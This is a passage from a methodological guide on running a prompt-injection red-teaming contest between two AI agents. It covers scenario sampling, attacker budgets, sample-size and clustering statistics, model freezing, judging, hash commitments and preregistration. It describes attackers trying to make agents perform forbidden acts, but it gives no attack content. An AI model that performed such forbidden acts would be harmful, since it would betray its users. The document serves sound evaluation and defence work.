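Official guidance helps with parts of the design. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, to check that they have enough test items and to consider keeping the items private. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, but it does not cover red teaming. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces AI 800-2, a draft guide that is also about automated tests. A later NIST draft,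 *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), is broad enough to include a contest. It describes four stages for building an assessment from an organisation's objectives.

### The claim

The organiser first writes down the claim that the contest will test, which is that attackers who have practised on their model succeed at different rates against model A and model B in the 40 final scenarios. An attempt succeeds if the agent performs the forbidden act, whether or not it conceals the act from the user, because the company would be harmed either way. The organiser also decides that the contest should be able to distinguish a success rate of 1 per cent from one of 2 per cent, assuming that a smaller gap would not change the company's choice.

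An organiser who sees the results before choosing an analysis can pick the one that gives the most attractive answer, perhaps without noticing. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated study of whether language models are swayed by an irrelevant number, as people often are. Across 2,430 reasonable versions of the study, the results ranged from a strong effect to a strong effect in the opposite direction.

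A contest offers fewer choices, but five two-way decisions still allow 32 different analyses. The organiser could divide by attempts or by judged submissions, require concealment or not, keep or drop attackers who gave up, count crashed runs as failures or leave them out, and include or exclude the hardest scenarios.

### The scenarios

A university team writes 50 scenarios, with no help from the two developers. Forty of them fall into four families: email, shopping, shared documents and coding. The team draws ten of the 40 at random for the development phase and keeps the other 30 for the final. The draw is random because people who pick by hand tend to put the clearest scenarios in one group and the most awkward in the other.

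The remaining ten scenarios are all about calendars and appear only in the final. They test whether the results change on an unfamiliar kind of task. Ten scenarios are too few to compare the models reliably, so the organiser labels this analysis *exploratory* in advance. Vaccaro's template for such studies requires researchers to separate exploratory analyses, which suggest hypotheses, from *confirmatory* ones, which test them.

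### The attackers and their budget

Attackers are sorted into groups of similar experience, and a computer then assigns each attacker to one model at random, so that both models face equally strong opposition. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, by contrast, participants could move between models. Having the same attacker try both models would partly cancel out differences in skill, but the second model would face someone who had already learned from attacking the first.

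The attackers know their model only by a made-up name. They may still recognise its style, so at the end the organiser asks each attacker to guess which model it was. If far more than half guess correctly, the anonymity has failed and the organiser should say so in the results statement.

For three weeks, attackers may study the model by practising on the ten development scenarios as often as they like. They then have one week to make 50 scored attempts, 25 on each of two final scenarios that the computer assigns to them. Fixing the number of scored attempts puts equal pressure on both models. Attackers can adapt from one scored attempt to the next, and the organiser records the order of the attempts so that readers can see how success grows over the 25 attempts on each scenario.

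They must use all their attempts, even after a success, or the most successful attackers would contribute the fewest attempts. The organiser pays them for finishing and ranks them for prizes only against others with the same model. Otherwise, people with the harder model would have less reason to continue. The Arena's prize fund was $40,000, which would pay about $118 each to the 340 attackers in this design. (Twenty of them attack a third model, known to be weak, as a positive control.)

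### How many attackers

The organiser uses the usual statistical standards. *Significance* of 5 per cent means that if the models are equally robust, the contest has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly finding a difference. *Power* of 80 per cent means that if the true rates are 1 and 2 per cent, it has an 80 per cent chance of finding one. If all attempts were independent, the number needed for each model would be

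*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. With *p*₁ = 0.01 and *p*₂ = 0.02, this is 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 attempts. Telling 0.5 per cent from 1 per cent would take about 4,700.

Attempts by the same person are correlated, so the organiser applies the correction for clusters from the section on attack rates. With 50 attempts per person and a correlation *ρ* of 0.05, the correction multiplies *n* by 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. The contest therefore needs about 8,000 attempts per model, from 160 attackers.

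Even a correlation as small as 0.05 can reflect large differences between attackers. The organiser would see roughly that value if one attacker in ten succeeded 11 per cent of the time and the rest 1 per cent. If one attacker in 20 succeeded 30 per cent of the time and the rest about half a per cent, the average would still be 2 per cent but the correlation would be about 0.2. The second pattern may be closer to a real contest, where a few people find an attack that works and repeat it.

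| Correlation within an attacker | Multiplier | Attempts per model | Attackers per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2,300 | 46 |
| 0.01 | 1.49 | 3,400 | 69 |
| 0.05 | 3.45 | 8,000 | 160 |
| 0.10 | 5.90 | 13,700 | 273 |
| 0.20 | 10.80 | 25,000 | 500 |

Asking each attacker for more attempts does little to reduce the number of attackers needed. With a correlation of 0.05 and 200 attempts each, the organiser would still need 127 attackers per model and about three times as many attempts in total. Even with unlimited attempts each, the organiser would need at least *nρ* attackers per model, or about 116.

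The organiser should estimate the correlation in a pilot with other attackers and scenarios. If it is 0.2, recruiting 1,000 people for two models is probably unrealistic, and the organiser should aim to detect a larger difference instead. The original plan is at least feasible. Most of the models that Dziemian and colleagues tested faced nearly as many people as it requires, and one faced 19,600 attempts, though many of those people attacked several models and most made few attempts.

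### Why more attempts cannot replace more scenarios

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, an announcement of a February 2026 report, distinguishes how well a model does on the items in a test from how well it would do on the wider population of similar items. A single score can seem to measure both. The model's performance on the wider population is less certain, because the test contains only a sample of it.

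Attack results can differ greatly between scenarios. In one scenario in *Adaptive Adversaries*, where an agent has to protect a password, attackers won 38 of 60 battles against Claude Opus 4.6 and 12 of 60 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. In another, which involves forged reviews of a research paper, they won none of 60 against Opus and 47 of 60 against Gemini. A contest with only one of these scenarios would have produced a clear winner that the other scenario would have reversed, and more attempts would have made the organiser more confident in that result. The researchers chose these two scenarios because of their large gaps, so most pairs will disagree less.

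Suppose that, across all the scenarios the university team might have written, model B's success rate averages one point higher than model A's, and the gap varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of two points. In a contest with *S* scenarios, the random choice of scenarios gives the average gap a standard error of about 2/√*S* points, or 0.45 points with 20 scenarios. To detect a one-point gap with 80 per cent power, the standard error from all sources combined must be no more than about 0.36 points.

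| Final scenarios | Attempts per model for a claim about similar scenarios |
|---|---|
| 20 | No number is enough |
| 40 | 37,000 |
| 60 | 17,000 |
| 100 | 12,000 |

The planned 8,000 attempts per model would have only about a 55 per cent chance of supporting the wider claim. The organiser therefore limits the main claim to the 40 final scenarios and reports a second, wider interval for scenarios like them. If writing scenarios is cheaper than recruiting attackers, the budget should go on more scenarios.

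### Freezing the models

Both models stay fixed from the day before practice begins until the last appeal is over. This lets attackers move last, for the reasons given in an earlier section. It also prevents the developers, who can see the attacks arriving on their servers, from repairing a weakness before the final week.

A provider may change a model's behaviour without changing its name, so Vaccaro asks researchers to record the exact version, the settings that control how much answers vary, the full instructions to the model and the dates of access. In this contest, the organiser records these details for the frozen model, along with whether the developer's filters are on. To check for unannounced changes, the organiser reruns a fixed set of development attacks every day and looks for shifts in the results that are larger than chance would explain.

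### Judging and appeals

A program checks whether the agent performed the forbidden act. Under Chouldechova and colleagues' formula for judge error, even a small difference in the program's error rate between the two models could ruin the comparison. Suppose attackers really succeed 0.5 per cent of the time against both models, and the program recognises every success. If it also counts 0.5 per cent of failures as successes on model A and 1.5 per cent on model B, the reported rates will be about 1 and 2 per cent. That is the difference the contest was designed to detect, but the true rates are equal.

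Two people check every recorded success without knowing which model it came from, and a third decides when they disagree. At success rates of 1 and 2 per cent, there will be about 240 successes to check, which is manageable. The nearly 16,000 failures are too many to check, so for these the organiser relies mainly on appeals. An attacker who thinks the program missed a success has a strong reason to appeal and 48 hours to do so. If an appeal reveals a fault in a scenario's program, the organiser corrects it and rescores that scenario for both models, since attackers on the other model may not have noticed the same fault.

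Judging rules can also restrict what attackers may try. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, a participant's account of a contest at a hacker conference, reports that the organisers began requiring English entries because the judges had difficulty with Japanese and Korean. This contest allows any language because the program checks what the agent did.

### Fingerprints of the hidden files

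The organiser can use a *hash* to show that they didn't change the scenarios or the analysis after seeing the results. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash, or to recover a file from its hash.

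Before practice begins, the organiser publishes a separate hash for each final scenario and its judging program, so that some scenarios can be revealed later while others stay secret. Each file also contains a long random number, because otherwise someone who guessed a scenario's exact contents could confirm the guess by calculating the hash. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes the general technique, called a *commitment*, in which the published string reveals nothing about the message and its owner cannot later pass off a different message as the original.

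The analysis plan needs no secrecy, so the organiser posts it in full along with its hash. Publishing a plan before collecting data is called *preregistration*, and medical researchers have done it for decades. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to held-out tests in two steps. Researchers register the problem, the data and the measure of success before training a model, then register again before opening the test data. A contest can do the same, registering the second time after the practice phase. By then the organiser knows how many attackers have stayed, but nobody has seen a final attempt.

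*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) applied a similar procedure to a test of language models. Its researchers hashed the system, the data, the scoring program and the hypotheses before producing any output, then ran each test once. They later found a flaw in their measurements and recorded an amendment to the third test before they had read any of its answers or scores. A plan can change in this way as long as readers can see what changed and what the researchers knew at the time. The paper also reports that one hypothesis failed on one set of questions and held on another.

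A hash shows that the organiser had a particular file when the hash appeared, but not whether the file was any good. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, published hashes of reports on software flaws that they could not yet disclose, and noted that the files "could be empty".

The date of a hash also needs outside evidence, so the organiser should use a registry that timestamps each entry. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public ledger of 7,349 such hashes but warns that the listed date comes from its own records and may be earlier than the date of the hash. An organiser could also register several plans and later reveal only the most convenient, so it has to state in the contest's announcement which registration counts. If a scenario breaks during the final, its hash stays on the list, marked as withdrawn, with the reason. Anthropic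 treats withdrawn entries in its ledger in much the same way.

A hash also doesn't show who has read the file. *Where Grounding Accuracy Lives on the IoU Curve* (2026), a paper on locating objects in images, withdrew its claim to a "test firewall" because earlier uses of the test data had influenced the researchers' later choices. It recommends a ledger recording who gains access, why, and whether this affected any decision. The university team keeps one from the day it writes the first scenario.

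Finally, the organiser could commit to one set of scenarios and run another. *TRUCE* (2024), a proposal for private tests, would prevent this with a cryptographic proof that the test used the committed files. This contest has a simpler check, because sixteen attackers work on each final scenario, eight for each model, and they can confirm that the committed file matches what they saw once the organiser reveals it.

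### A model results statement

The organiser publishes the following with the headline figures.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Claim | In 40 scenarios, practised attackers succeeded less often against model A than against model B. |
| Budget | Each of 160 attackers per model had three weeks of unlimited practice, then 25 attempts on each of two new scenarios. By the 25th attempt, attackers had succeeded at least once in 9 per cent of their assigned scenarios with A and 15 per cent with B. |
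| Denominator | All 8,000 scored attempts per model. Attackers succeeded in 96 against A (1.2 per cent) and 168 against B (2.1 per cent). |
| Interval | The difference is 0.9 points, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.2 to 1.6 in these scenarios and −0.1 to 1.9 in similar ones. |
| Shift tested | Attackers had not seen the final scenarios. In the ten on calendars, an unfamiliar task, the rates were 1.5 and 2.3 per cent, too uncertain to compare. |
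| Who held the data | A university wrote and stored the scenarios. Both developers could see them on their servers during the final week. |
| What is not shown | How often either model would fail in real use, how it would resist a longer search on one scenario, whether it recognised the test, or whether it is safe enough to deploy. |

The company has good evidence that model A did better in these scenarios, but only suggestive evidence that it would do better in others like them, because the second interval includes zero. If the organiser had treated all the attempts as independent, the first interval would have been 0.5 to 1.3, which is far too narrow. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) criticises the common practice of putting the highest score in bold without testing whether the difference is significant. Doing that here would have hidden how weak the evidence is for other scenarios.

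### When the entries are defences or detectors

If teams enter filters to protect a single model, the organiser is measuring the entries themselves. The organiser then needs to limit scored submissions and keep a second hidden set of attacks, for the reasons given in the section on repeated feedback. Teams submit their software on the freeze date, and the organiser publishes a hash of each entry so that nobody can swap in a better one.

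A full attack on each of 20 filters would take 3,200 attackers. The organiser can instead run every filter on a common set of messages first, then give attackers time to study a few of the filters. The organiser should not choose these finalists by average score alone, because the winner of the 2017 image contest did so badly against its worst attack.

Running two filters on identical messages can reduce the number of messages the first stage needs, because only the messages on which the filters disagree help to tell them apart. Suppose one filter misses 1 per cent of attacks and the other misses the same ones plus another 1 per cent. Telling them apart then takes about 780 independent messages instead of 2,300. If their mistakes are unrelated, this reduction disappears. The organiser also has to say in advance which filters will be compared. Twenty entries make 190 pairs, and if all the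 filters were equally good, testing every pair at the 5 per cent level would produce nine or ten false differences on average.

The organiser also tests each filter on harmless messages, including some that look suspicious, such as a real email from the finance department that tells staff to change a payment. The organiser needs as many harmless messages to distinguish false-alarm rates of 1 and 2 per cent as attacks to distinguish miss rates of 1 and 2 per cent.

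For detectors of fakes or trojans, the organiser can sequester all the test data. NIST has begun to test AI models this way, starting with models that process both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. The organiser then has to base the sample-size calculation on the number of independent sources, such as video generators or methods of planting a trojan, rather than the number of files.
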